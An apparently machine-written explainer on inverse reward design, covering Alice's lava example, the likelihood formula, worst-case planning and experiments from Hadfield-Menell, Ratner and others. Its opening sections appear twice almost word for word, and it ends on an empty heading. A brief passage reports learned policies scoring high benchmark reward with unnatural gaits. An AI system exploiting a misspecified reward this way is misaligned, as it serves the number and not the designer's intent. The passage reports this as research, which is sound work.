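# Treating designed rewards as evidence with neural networks and learned features

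## How a written reward can serve as evidence

Inverse reward design infers what the designer of an artificial agent wants from the reward function the designer wrote. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, higher for better, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning learns to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers ordinarily treat the function they write as the definition of the task. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed treating it as evidence about the task instead, and using it to infer a probability distribution over what the designer might have meant. They developed the method for simple reward functions in small grid worlds. Later researchers have tried to extend it to neural networks, features that a machine learns for itself, and observations with many dimensions.

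### Agents, trajectories and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment to perform a task. The environment is always in some state, such as a robot standing on a particular square of a map. The agent picks an action, such as a step north, and the environment moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards in that run. A *planner* is any algorithm that takes an environment and a reward function and finds a policy with a high expected return.

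The simplest reward functions are weighted sums of features. A *feature* is a number that describes a state, such as 1 if the square is grass and 0 if it isn't, and the designer gives each feature a weight. The return adds up the rewards along a trajectory, so it depends only on the trajectory's total for each feature, such as how many grass squares it crossed, how many dirt squares it crossed, and whether it reached the target. These totals are the trajectory's *feature counts*, written φ. If w is the list of weights, the return is w·φ, the sum of each total multiplied by its weight.

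*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which language models write and revise reward code. It found that most of the resulting functions are still weighted sums, and that later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients.

People are not very good at writing reward functions. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The study also asked 30 experts to train an agent in a simple grid world, and 53% wrote a reward function whose optimal policy differed significantly from what they intended. This was partly because the experts tended to judge each move on its own, while the learning algorithm adds up rewards over a whole trajectory.

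Published benchmarks have similar faults. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that nine learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward on a simulated humanoid's walking and crawling tasks. The raters, two of the paper's authors, judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place earned about as much reward.

### The robot and the lava

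Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate their idea with the example of Alice, an engineer building a robot that must drive to a target. She expects it to encounter grass lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a function that rewards quick arrival and driving on dirt rather than grass. The deployed robot then encounters lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her function gives it no sensible value, and a robot that maximises the function may drive straight in.

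The *true reward* would express what Alice wants, including about lava, but nobody has written it down. The *proxy reward* is the one she wrote for a particular setting, the *training environment*, where it works well.

There was no lava where Alice tested her robot, so a reward function that penalised lava would have produced the same driving. Her leaving the penalty out is therefore not evidence that she doesn't mind lava. Her choice of reward is evidence that she objects to grass, because otherwise she would have had no reason to send the robot the long way round it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalise this reasoning by assuming that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that is better by the designer's true goals.

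A written reward can be interpreted the way people interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) makes the same point more generally. A person who writes a reward function is choosing from a set of functions she might have written, and each option should be valued by the behaviour it would produce. The paper also treats a demonstration, a comparison of two trajectories and even a press of the off switch as choices of this kind, each from its own set of options.

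As a formula, the assumption is

P(proxy | w) = exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate for the true weights, and P(proxy | w) is the probability that a designer with those true weights would write this proxy for this training environment. The symbol φ stands for the feature counts of the behaviour that the proxy produces in that environment, so w·φ is the true value of that behaviour if w is correct. The proxy's own weights affect the formula only through this behaviour.

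β describes how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. At β = 0 she picks one at random, and when β is large she almost always picks one of the best available. Each extra unit of true return makes a proxy e^β times as likely to be chosen. Jeon and colleagues derive this exponential form by assuming that a person settles for a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best, and then taking the distribution that assumes the least beyond that. A wider margin means a smaller β.

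The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over every proxy that the designer could have written, each with its own feature counts φ. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one and stops the inference from favouring a candidate reward merely because it scores every trajectory highly. Adding five points to a candidate's reward for every trajectory multiplies the numerator and Z(w) by the same factor, so the likelihood does not change.

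Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the probability of w after seeing the proxy. It is proportional to P(proxy | w) times the *prior*, the probability of w before seeing the proxy.

### A worked example

Suppose that reaching the target is worth 20 points, each square of dirt costs 1 and each square of grass costs 3. Two candidates for the true reward agree on all of this. The lava-neutral reward gives lava a weight of 0, and the lava-averse reward gives it −100. The training environment offers two routes to the target, a long dirt path and a shortcut over the grass. When the robot goes to work, its new environment offers a crossing over one square of lava and a detour that avoids it. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

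| Route | Dirt squares | Grass squares | Lava squares | Return, lava-neutral reward | Return, lava-averse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: dirt path | 8 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Training: grass shortcut | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Deployment: lava crossing | 3 | 0 | 1 | 17 | −83 |
| Deployment: detour | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Alice writes a proxy with the right weights for the target, dirt and grass and nothing for lava. In the training environment it sends the robot down the dirt path. To keep the normalising constant short, suppose there was only one other proxy she might have written, with no penalty for grass, which would have sent the robot over the grass shortcut. Suppose also that β is 0.5 and that the robot always takes the best route by the proxy it has. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the robot be a little noisy, so their φ is an average over trajectories.)

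If the lava-neutral reward is the true one, the probability of Alice's proxy is e^6 / (e^6 + e^3), or about 0.95. If the lava-averse reward is the true one, the returns of both training routes don't change, so the probability is the same. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. An agent that gave the lava-averse reward a 5% chance before reading Alice's function should still give it 5% afterwards.

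This result does not depend on the small number of proxies or the value of β. In a training environment without lava, any proxy leads to a route with a lava count of 0, and multiplying that count by −100 still gives 0.

The agent does learn something about grass from Alice's choice. A third candidate for the true reward has no penalty for grass. Under it, the dirt path is still worth 12, but the grass shortcut is now worth 18, so the probability that Alice chooses her proxy falls to e^6 / (e^6 + e^9), or about 0.05. Her choice is about 20 times as likely under the candidates that penalise grass.

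Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also say informally that two rewards which would produce similar behaviour in training should count as equally likely. This is slightly stronger than what the formula implies. Doubling every weight in the lava-neutral reward leaves the dirt path the better route, but it widens the gap between the routes from 6 points to 12 and raises the likelihood from 0.95 to above 0.99. The likelihoods match only if the candidate rewards give the same differences in return between training behaviours, not just the same best behaviour.

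A feature can also stay undetermined in more ordinary cases than the lava example. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes Alice, who writes a reward function for an assistant that buys plane tickets. She adjusts the weights until the assistant picks the right ticket in training, a $7 nonstop flight. Because the assistant never wrongly picked an overnight flight, she forgets to penalise them, and it later buys her a cheap overnight ticket that she doesn't want. Her function shows that the nonstop flight was the best on offer, but little else. Mindermann and colleagues remark that a human who knew only that Alice dislikes layovers would struggle to guess how she feels about flying at night.

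### Planning with an uncertain reward

A robot with a posterior over rewards can still enter the lava if it picks the route with the highest expected return. The return is a weighted sum, so averaging it over many possible weights gives the same result as computing it once with the average weights. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) plan this way for simplicity and acknowledge that it disregards the uncertainty.

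In the example, a 5% chance of −100 and a 95% chance of 0 give lava an average weight of −5. Crossing then scores 20 − 3 − 5 = 12 points, more than the detour's 10, so the robot drives into the lava. It behaves exactly as it would if Alice had told it that lava is worth −5.

By the standard theory of choice under risk, that choice isn't a mistake, provided that 5% and −100 are the right numbers. But Alice supplied neither number. Her proxy didn't cover lava, so both came from the prior, which somebody had to make up. This seems to me the best case for caution, because the average reflects only those guesses where the evidence adds nothing.

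## How a written reward can serve as evidence

Inverse reward design uses the reward function that an artificial agent's designer wrote to infer what the designer wants. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, higher for better, and in reinforcement learning an agent learns to collect as high a total as it can. Engineers usually treat the function they write as the definition of the task. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating it as evidence about the task instead, and using it to infer a probability distribution over what the designer might have meant. The paper developed the method for simple reward functions in small grid worlds. Later researchers have tried to extend it to neural networks, to features that a machine learns for itself, and to observations with many dimensions.

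### Agents, trajectories and rewards

Reinforcement learning models a task as an agent interacting with an environment. At each moment the environment is in some state, such as a robot's position on a map. The agent picks an action, such as a step north, and the environment moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions. A *trajectory* is one complete run of states and actions, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way. A *planner* is any algorithm that takes an environment and a reward function and finds a policy with a high expected return.

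The simplest reward functions are weighted sums of features. A *feature* is a number that describes a state, such as 1 if the square is grass and 0 if it isn't, and the designer gives each feature a weight. Because the return adds up rewards, it depends only on a trajectory's totals, such as how many grass squares it crossed, how many dirt squares it crossed, and whether it reached the target. These totals are its *feature counts*, written φ. With w for the list of weights, the return is w·φ, the sum of each total multiplied by its weight.

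Written rewards are still usually weighted sums. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems in which language models write and revise reward code, notes that most of the functions these systems produce take this form, and that later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients.

People are not very good at writing reward functions. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. It also reports that, of 30 experts asked to train an agent in a simple grid world, 53% wrote a reward function whose optimal policy differed significantly from what they intended. Part of the reason was that the experts tended to judge each move separately, while the learning algorithm sums the rewards over a whole trajectory.

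Published benchmarks have similar faults. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that nine of its learned policies for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. The raters, two of the paper's authors, judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place earned about as much reward.

### The robot and the lava

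Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate their idea with Alice, an engineer building a robot that must drive to a target. She expects it to encounter grass lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that rewards quick arrival and favours dirt over grass. Once deployed, the robot encounters lava. Because Alice never thought about lava, her function doesn't account for it sensibly, and a robot that maximises the function may drive straight in.

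The *true reward* is the function that would express what Alice wants, including about lava, but nobody has written it down. The *proxy reward* is the function she wrote with a particular setting in mind, the *training environment*, where it works well.

There was no lava anywhere Alice tested her robot, so a reward function that penalised lava would have produced the same driving. Her leaving the penalty out is therefore no sign that she doesn't mind lava. Her choice is evidence that she objects to the robot driving on grass, because otherwise she would have had no reason to send it the long way round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalise this reasoning by assuming that a designer is likely to write a given proxy reward to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment.

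They compare this to the way people interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) make the point more generally in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat writing a reward function as choosing from a set of functions that the person might have written, and they value each option by the behaviour it would produce. They also treat a demonstration, a comparison of two trajectories and even a press of the off switch as choices, each from its own set of options.

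As a formula, the assumption is

P(proxy | w) = exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate for the true weights, and P(proxy | w) is the probability that a designer whose true weights are w would write this proxy for this training environment. The symbol φ stands for the feature counts of the behaviour the proxy produces there, so w·φ is what that behaviour is worth if w is correct. The proxy's weights affect P(proxy | w) only through the behaviour they produce.

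The number β describes how well the designer chooses a proxy reward. At β = 0 she picks one at random, and when β is very large she almost always picks one of the best available. In between, each extra unit of true return makes a proxy e^β times as likely to be chosen. Jeon and colleagues derive this exponential form by assuming that a person settles for a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best, where a wider margin means a smaller β.

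The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over every proxy the designer could have written, each with its own feature counts. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. This division also stops the inference from favouring candidate rewards merely because they give every trajectory a high score. Adding five points to a candidate's score for every trajectory multiplies the numerator and Z(w) by the same factor, so its likelihood doesn't change.

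By Bayes' rule, the *posterior* (the probability of w after seeing the proxy) is proportional to P(proxy | w) times the *prior* (the probability of w before seeing it).

### A worked example

Suppose that reaching the target is worth 20 points, each square of dirt costs 1 and each square of grass costs 3. Two candidates for the true reward agree on all of this. The lava-neutral reward gives lava a weight of 0, and the lava-averse reward gives it −100. The training environment offers a long dirt path to the target and a shortcut over the grass. When the robot goes to work, its new environment offers a crossing over one square of lava and a detour that avoids it. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

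| Route | Dirt squares | Grass squares | Lava squares | Return, lava-neutral reward | Return, lava-averse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: dirt path | 8 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Training: grass shortcut | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Deployment: lava crossing | 3 | 0 | 1 | 17 | −83 |
| Deployment: detour | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Alice writes a proxy with the right weights for the target, dirt and grass and nothing for lava. In the training environment it sends the robot down the dirt path. To keep the normalising constant short, suppose there was only one other proxy she might have written, with no penalty for grass, which would have sent the robot over the grass shortcut. Suppose also that β is 0.5 and that the robot always takes the best route by the proxy it has. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the robot be a little noisy, so their φ is an average over trajectories.)

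If the lava-neutral reward is the true one, the probability of Alice's proxy is e^6 / (e^6 + e^3), or about 0.95. If the lava-averse reward is the true one, both training routes have the same returns as before, so the probability is the same. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. An agent that gave the lava-averse reward a 5% chance before reading Alice's function should still give it 5% afterwards.

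The result would be the same with more proxies or a different β. In a training environment without lava, every proxy leads to a route with a lava count of 0, so a lava weight of −100 adds 0 to the route's reward.

The result is different for a candidate true reward with no penalty for grass. The dirt path is still worth 12, but the grass shortcut is now worth 18, so the probability of Alice's proxy falls to e^6 / (e^6 + e^9), or about 0.05. Her proxy is therefore about 20 times as likely under the candidates that penalise grass.

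Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also put the idea informally, saying that rewards which would produce similar behaviour in training should count as equally likely. This is slightly stronger than what the formula implies. Doubling every weight in the lava-neutral reward leaves the dirt path the better route, but it widens the gap between the routes from 6 points to 12 and raises the likelihood from 0.95 to above 0.99. The likelihoods are certain to match only if the candidate rewards give the same gaps between training behaviours, not just the same best behaviour.

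A feature can also stay undetermined for more ordinary reasons. In an example from *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), Alice writes a reward function for an assistant that buys plane tickets. She adjusts the weights until the assistant picks the right ticket in training, a $7 nonstop flight. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picked one, and it later buys her a cheap overnight ticket that she doesn't want. Mindermann and colleagues note that even a human who knew only that Alice dislikes layovers would struggle to guess how she feels about flying at night.

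### Planning with an uncertain reward

A robot with a posterior over rewards can still enter the lava if it picks the route with the highest expected return. The return is a weighted sum, so averaging it over many possible weights gives the same result as computing it once with the average weights. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) plan this way for simplicity in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, and acknowledge that it disregards the uncertainty.

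In the example, a 5% chance of −100 and a 95% chance of 0 average out to a lava weight of −5. The crossing then scores 20 − 3 − 5 = 12 points, more than the detour's 10, so the robot drives into the lava. It behaves as it would if Alice had told it that the lava weight was −5.

That isn't a mistake under the standard theory of choice under risk if 5% and −100 are the right numbers. But Alice's proxy carried no information about lava, so both numbers came from the prior, which somebody had to make up. That is a good reason to be cautious where the proxy provides no evidence.

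Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the agent plan for the worst case. It samples candidate weights from the posterior, scores each route using the candidate that rates that route lowest, and takes the route with the highest score. The lava crossing scores −83 and the detour scores 10, so the robot takes the detour. The agent can pick the worst candidate once for the whole trajectory or again at every step. In a preliminary comparison, picking at every step was substantially more robust. They suspect this is because a limited sample is more likely to contain a low weight for each kind of terrain, spread across different candidates, than a single candidate with low weights for all of them.

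Worst-case planning needs a reference point, unlike planning for expected return, because rewards have no natural zero. If the encoding happens to give one of two actions a value of zero on every feature, that action scores 0 whatever the weights, and the agent will choose it unless the other action is better under every candidate set of weights. Inverse Reward Design therefore measures each route against a fixed reference, such as the starting state or the feature counts from training.

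*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) shows the same contrast in a small computed example, where the posterior comes from a demonstration rather than a proxy reward. In its grid world, the short route to the goal crosses one tile of unknown reward. An agent that plans with the posterior mean values the short route at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2, so it crosses the tile. When the agent plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing drops to 2.7 and it takes the detour.

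A cautious robot that avoids whatever its designer never considered will avoid lava, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

### What the method takes as given

In the calculation above, someone had supplied a feature that distinguished lava from dirt and grass, so there was a weight for lava to be uncertain about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested their method on the harder problem of raw observations without such a feature.

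The method also needs a planner, because computing φ requires planning with the proxy, and computing the normalising constant requires planning with every other proxy the designer might have written. The planner should resemble the agent the designer was working with. Booth and colleagues regard their study as support for inverse reward design. It supports the premise that written rewards are unreliable specifications, but it also raises a problem for the likelihood. Their experts' rewards failed in the environment they were written for, and 68% of the experts had fitted their reward to one particular learning algorithm or its settings. If an exact planner uses such a reward, the resulting feature counts may describe behaviour that the designer never saw and would not have approved.

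The agent also has to know the training environment. Suppose it wrongly believed that Alice had tested her robot on a map with a lava shortcut. Her proxy would have sent the robot over the lava there, and a designer who minded lava would be unlikely to have written it, so the posterior would shift towards the lava-neutral reward. The agent would then take the proxy's omission of lava as evidence that the robot may cross it, when the omission actually carries no information.

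Finally, the prior has to include something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain encoded as red, green and blue colour values. Probably no weighted sum of these three values represents what Alice wants, and inference can't find a reward that isn't among the candidates. Planning for the worst case doesn't help much either, because the worst case is chosen from the same candidates.

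## Tests of the original method on raw observations and on a robot arm

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a simulated grid world based on the story of Alice and her robot. The robot moves north, south, east or west over dirt, grass and lava towards a target. Its training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map has dirt and grass in the same ratio, but 5% of its squares are lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

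A robot is unlikely to miss even that little lava by luck. If lava fell on squares at random, a ten-square route that ignored it would touch it about 40% of the time. (The maps in the experiment favour patches of a single terrain, which makes the chance somewhat lower.)

In two easy versions of the test, the robot has ready-made terrain features. One version has a feature for each terrain, including lava, as in the worked example above. In the other, two sensors each report whether a square is dirt, grass or target. The sensors always agree in training, but on the test map the first reports lava as grass and the second reports it as the target. Alice could have based her proxy on either sensor with the same result in training, so her choice doesn't show which one to trust. An agent that plans for the worst case heads for a square that both sensors report as the target. In both versions, an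 agent using inverse reward design encountered lava less often than a literal agent, which just maximises the proxy.

### Fifty numbers per square

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their easy versions unrealistic because a designer who has never thought about lava won't have built a feature for it. In the harder versions, the robot has no terrain features. Instead, it observes 50 numbers for each square, which the simulator draws from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in 50 dimensions) with its own mean and spread for each terrain. Squares of the same terrain therefore form a cluster, and the robot never encounters the lava cluster in training.

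The designer still thinks in terms of dirt, grass and target, but has to write the reward as a function of 50 numbers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered two ways to do this. In the first, the designer collects 1,000 samples of the three safe terrains and fits a linear regression to the values +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The resulting proxy is a list of 50 weights. In the second, the designer trains a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attaches the same three values to its outputs. Both proxies give lava an arbitrary value, because the designer had no lava samples to fit.

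With the regression proxy, the results were much like those of the easy versions, and the agent that used inverse reward design avoided the lava. With the classifier proxy, every method did much worse, including the literal agent. The paper shows the shares in a bar chart and doesn't state them in the text, so the results are more useful as a ranking than as exact rates. (The researchers tried two approximations to the normalising constant, which the next section explains.)

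The agent could avoid lava without a lava feature because the training map left most of the 50 weights undetermined. As a smaller example, suppose each observation had only two numbers, averaging (1, 0) on dirt, (3, 0) on grass and (2, 5) on lava. A first weight of −1 makes dirt worth −1 and grass worth −3. The second weight has no effect on either, because the second number averages zero on both. But lava is worth −2 if the second weight is 0, −102 if it is −20, and 98 if it is +20. All three candidates predict the same average rewards on the training map, so Alice's proxy is no evidence for one over another. A worst-case planner plans for the −102 and avoids the lava.

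With 50 numbers there is much more room for this. The average rewards of dirt, grass and target put at most three constraints on the 50 weights, which leaves at least 47 independent ways to change the weights without changing those averages. Some of these changes will raise or lower the value of lava, unless lava's average reading happens to be a combination of the other three. Individual squares vary around their averages, so a real training map narrows the weights down somewhat further, but it can still leave lava's value undetermined.

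The agent avoids lava because lava's readings differ from those of every terrain on the training map, not because lava is dangerous. It would avoid the unexpected pot of gold for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly describe the result as a generic incentive to avoid novel states. Their only baseline was the literal agent, so the experiment can't show whether the inference improves on a simpler rule, such as staying away from any square whose readings are far from all the training samples.

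The test may also have suited a cautious agent because its two maps were so similar that the robot could usually find a route much like one from training. The researchers suspect this similarity explains why the average feature counts from the training map worked best of the reference points they compared for worst-case planning. In an environment with no familiar route, caution alone would have given the agent little guidance in choosing among unfamiliar ones.

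### Why the classifier made the task harder

The classifier has only three labels, so it must label every lava square as dirt, grass or target. A map with several lava squares gives it several chances to label one as a target, and a literal agent will then treat that square as its goal. As a result, even the literal agent did worse with the classifier than with the regression proxy.

Inverse reward design has a further difficulty here because it searches for weights on the 50 raw numbers, while the proxy's behaviour now depends on labels. Labelling is non-linear. A small change in the readings can switch a square from dirt to target and raise its reward from 0.1 to 1, a jump that a weighted sum of the readings can't reproduce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that the inference has to both find a linear reward that matches the behaviour and work out how uncertain that reward is. The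 regression proxy makes the first task much easier because it is already a weighted sum of the same numbers.

The harder case is also the more natural one. In the paper's opening story, Alice trains a perception system to recognise grass and dirt and defines her reward on its output. Engineers who work with cameras usually do something similar, because it is much easier to choose a reward for grass than for the 31st number in a reading.

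### Three colours that defeat a weighted sum

In the 50-number test, the agent's candidate rewards included some that penalise lava. If the observations were instead the red, green and blue colour values that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn about, the candidates might not include a reward that penalises lava and also gets the other terrains right.

Three colours are enough to show why. Suppose that the path is red brick, the target is yellow and lava is orange, with colour values between 0 and 1. (The colours and rewards are again invented.)

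| Terrain | Red | Green | Blue | True reward | Weighted sum that fits path and target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brick path | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Lava | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −100 | 9.5 |
| Target | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A weight of −1 on red and 21 on green gives the path and the target their true rewards, but it also makes lava worth −1 + 10.5 = 9.5 points. Lava's orange is halfway between the path's red and the target's yellow, so any weighted sum puts lava's value halfway between theirs. Adding a constant to the reward for every square doesn't help, because it changes all three values by the same amount. To make lava worth −100 while keeping the path at −1, the designer would have to make the target worth −199.

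The inference makes the problem worse. Alice's proxy sends the robot to the target, which is good evidence that she prefers yellow squares to red ones. But every candidate reward that ranks yellow above red also ranks orange lava above red brick, so stronger evidence about the target makes the agent more confident that lava is better than brick. Worst-case planning can't correct this, because even the candidate that rates lava lowest still ranks it above brick.

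Mindermann and colleagues produced a failure of this kind when testing their method, active inverse reward design. The agent asks the designer a series of questions, such as which of a few proxy rewards is best, and updates its posterior after each answer. In one test, the true reward was quadratic, so it depended on products of features as well as on the features themselves. An agent that assumed the reward was a weighted sum of the original features became confident about the true reward and then did badly in new environments.

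The method worked well once its candidates included quadratic rewards, even though the designer still answered questions only about linear proxies. Candidates for the true reward can differ in form from the proxy because the likelihood depends on the behaviour the proxy produces. Using only weighted sums is therefore a limitation of the 2017 experiments rather than of the idea. But someone still had to decide that products of features were the right terms to add. A quadratic reward with 20 features has hundreds of such terms, and nobody has a comparable list of terms for camera images.

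### Separate rewards for a simulated arm

These tests used only simulated designers. A reviewer of the 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought its toy problems were suitable as a proof of concept, but wanted to see the method tested on a real-world task with a reward designed by a human.

The following year, Ratner and colleagues had people write the rewards. They were interested in a common frustration of reward design, which is that an adjustment that fixes a robot's behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. They proposed letting the designer write a separate reward for each environment and treating each one as evidence about a single true reward. The posterior multiplies the likelihoods together:

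P(w | proxy 1, …, proxy N) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy 1 | w) × … × P(proxy N | w)

Each factor is the original method's likelihood for one environment. Multiplying the factors assumes that the designer chose each proxy based only on the true reward and the proxy's own environment. The proxy for a room without a vase gives no information about how the robot should behave near vases, but the proxy for a room with a vase can.

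The main experiment used a simulation of the Jaco, a robot arm with seven joints, in rooms with a table, a vase and a person. The reward was a weighted sum of four features. Three depended on how close the robot's hand was to the person's head, the person's torso and the vase, and the fourth was the hand's distance from the table. Participants set the four weights with sliders, and TrajOpt, a motion planner that works by numerical optimisation, computed the resulting movement for them to watch.

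The researchers chose a true reward so they could measure success against it. They kept it hidden and showed participants the movement it produced. Sixty people, recruited through the online work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, tried to find weights that reproduced that movement, once with a separate reward for each environment and once with a single reward for all of them.

Separate rewards did better on every measure. Ratner and colleagues scored the results by *regret*, the amount by which a robot's true return falls short of the best possible. Across the arm experiment and a grid-world experiment with 30 participants, separate design took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in environments that the designers hadn't seen. Participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. In the arm experiment alone, the differences in regret and ease of use were significant at p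 < 0.0001, and the difference in time at p < 0.01.

In these comparisons, the designers worked on one environment at a time, and the robot also treated their rewards as evidence instead of obeying them. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the single reward that each participant had written for all the environments. This reduced regret in the grid world, so the inference helped even with rewards written in the ordinary way. Among the tests described here, that result is the most direct evidence that the inference improves on taking people's rewards literally. In both experiments, separate rewards still led to significantly lower regret than the single reward with inference.

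In further grid-world experiments with five types of terrain in total, separate design had a clear advantage when each environment contained three or four of them. The two processes performed about the same with only two types, where the trade-offs were easy either way, and with all five, where the designer had to consider every type at once in each environment. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

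In another of these experiments, the researchers varied how many different rewards would produce the desired route in a given environment. When few rewards would do so, participants took longer to find one, but the resulting posterior led to lower regret. One would expect this if rewards are evidence, because a proxy that works in such a demanding environment rules out most of the possible true rewards.

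The arm's seven joints make planning harder but don't complicate the reward inference, which handles only four weights. The researchers chose the four features, and the simulation supplied the positions needed to calculate them, so the inference could find the true reward without learning what a head or a vase looks like. Participants could also see the desired movement, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted, which Ratner and colleagues name as a limitation. The test rooms contained no counterpart to lava, and the robot planned with the average reward, so the study is evidence about combining rewards but not about caution towards the unexpected.

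### The features in later tests

The direct successors to inverse reward design have mostly improved the questions put to the designer and kept the inputs simple. Mindermann and colleagues used two domains, both with a simulated designer answering the questions. In the first, an agent chooses among 100 flights, each described by 20 numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. In the second, the agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid with walls and 20 objects, which are either "hot" (worth approaching) or "cold" (best avoided). The features are the agent's distances to the objects. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, so it doesn't solve the original lava problem.

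*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) addresses that problem by changing the training environments. The method takes the designer's current reward, looks for an environment that would be especially informative about the true reward, and asks the designer to revise the reward with that environment in mind. The current reward often fails in these environments. He and Dragan tested the method with simulated designers and with 14 robotics experts, in a simplified simulator where a car has to merge into the leftmost of three lanes. The experts' rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions or driving off the road, when the method chose the environments than when the researchers chose them at random or by a simple measure of difficulty.

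The simulator has hundreds of thousands of possible environments, but they differ only in where two other cars and two traffic cones start. The reward is a weighted sum of six features, covering the car's speed, its steering and acceleration, its lane, and how close it comes to other cars, obstacles and the edge of the road. He and Dragan define the problem broadly enough to include a neural network that computes rewards from raw input, but their experiments don't use one.

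Their speed feature is an example of what a designer does by hand. It is the negative squared difference between the car's speed and a desired speed. If the weighted sum included the speed itself instead, it could only favour going faster or slower, not a particular speed. The designer has to know this and build the right curve into the feature before inference starts. The colour example fails because nobody has built an equivalent feature for orange.

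A later method, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), also addresses features that are missing from training. It groups environments into batches and carries the posterior over from each batch to the next, so that the agent can keep learning after deployment. In one experiment, new features appeared with every batch, and the agent still reached optimal performance after about 40 updates. The experiment used a 12-by-12 grid with simulated answers, and the "new" features were already in the agent's list of inputs but had been zero in earlier batches. It therefore shows that the agent can learn a feature's weight once the feature appears, but not how the agent would acquire a feature that nobody had provided.

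### From clusters to images

The 50-number experiment is the only one of these tests in which the robot had no features that someone had made for the task. It is less of a step towards cameras than it might seem. An image is also a long list of numbers, but the length of the list wasn't what made the experiment difficult, and in one respect it helped. In a space with 50 dimensions, the centres of four clusters almost never line up as the three colours did. A weighted sum can then give each centre any value the designer likes, including −100 for lava, so the candidates are sure to include something close to the true reward if the clusters are reasonably tight.

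Images don't generally form clusters of this kind. Suppose a camera has two pixels, each either bright or dark. Dirt looks the same in both pixels, bright in sunlight and dark in shade, while lava has glowing cracks, so one pixel is bright and the other dark. If the two possible patterns for each terrain are equally common, the average dirt image and the average lava image are the same uniform grey. Any weighted sum of the two pixels then gives dirt and lava the same average reward, so no choice of weights can make the robot avoid lava in general without also making it avoid dirt.

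A larger image has the same problem. A weighted sum gives each pixel a fixed effect on the reward, whatever the other pixels show, so an orange pixel counts the same whether it belongs to lava, a traffic cone or a sunset. The same cone also has a different effect when it moves to another part of the picture.

Uncertainty is also less informative with images. Dirt and grass in Lavaland came from the same distributions in testing as in training, so lava was the only new thing on the map, and avoiding anything new was enough. Outdoor images constantly contain new shadows, reflections and weather. An agent that takes the worst case over every weight its training images leave undetermined would have reason to avoid a wet path as well as lava. To avoid only lava, it needs features that depend on the terrain but vary little with the light.

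Neural networks can learn features like these, and a weighted sum of learned features may be able to express rewards that a weighted sum of pixels can't. But the network adds a non-linear step between the observation and the reward. The classifier proxy also did this on a small scale, and made Lavaland much harder for every method Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried.

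## What makes the posterior expensive to compute

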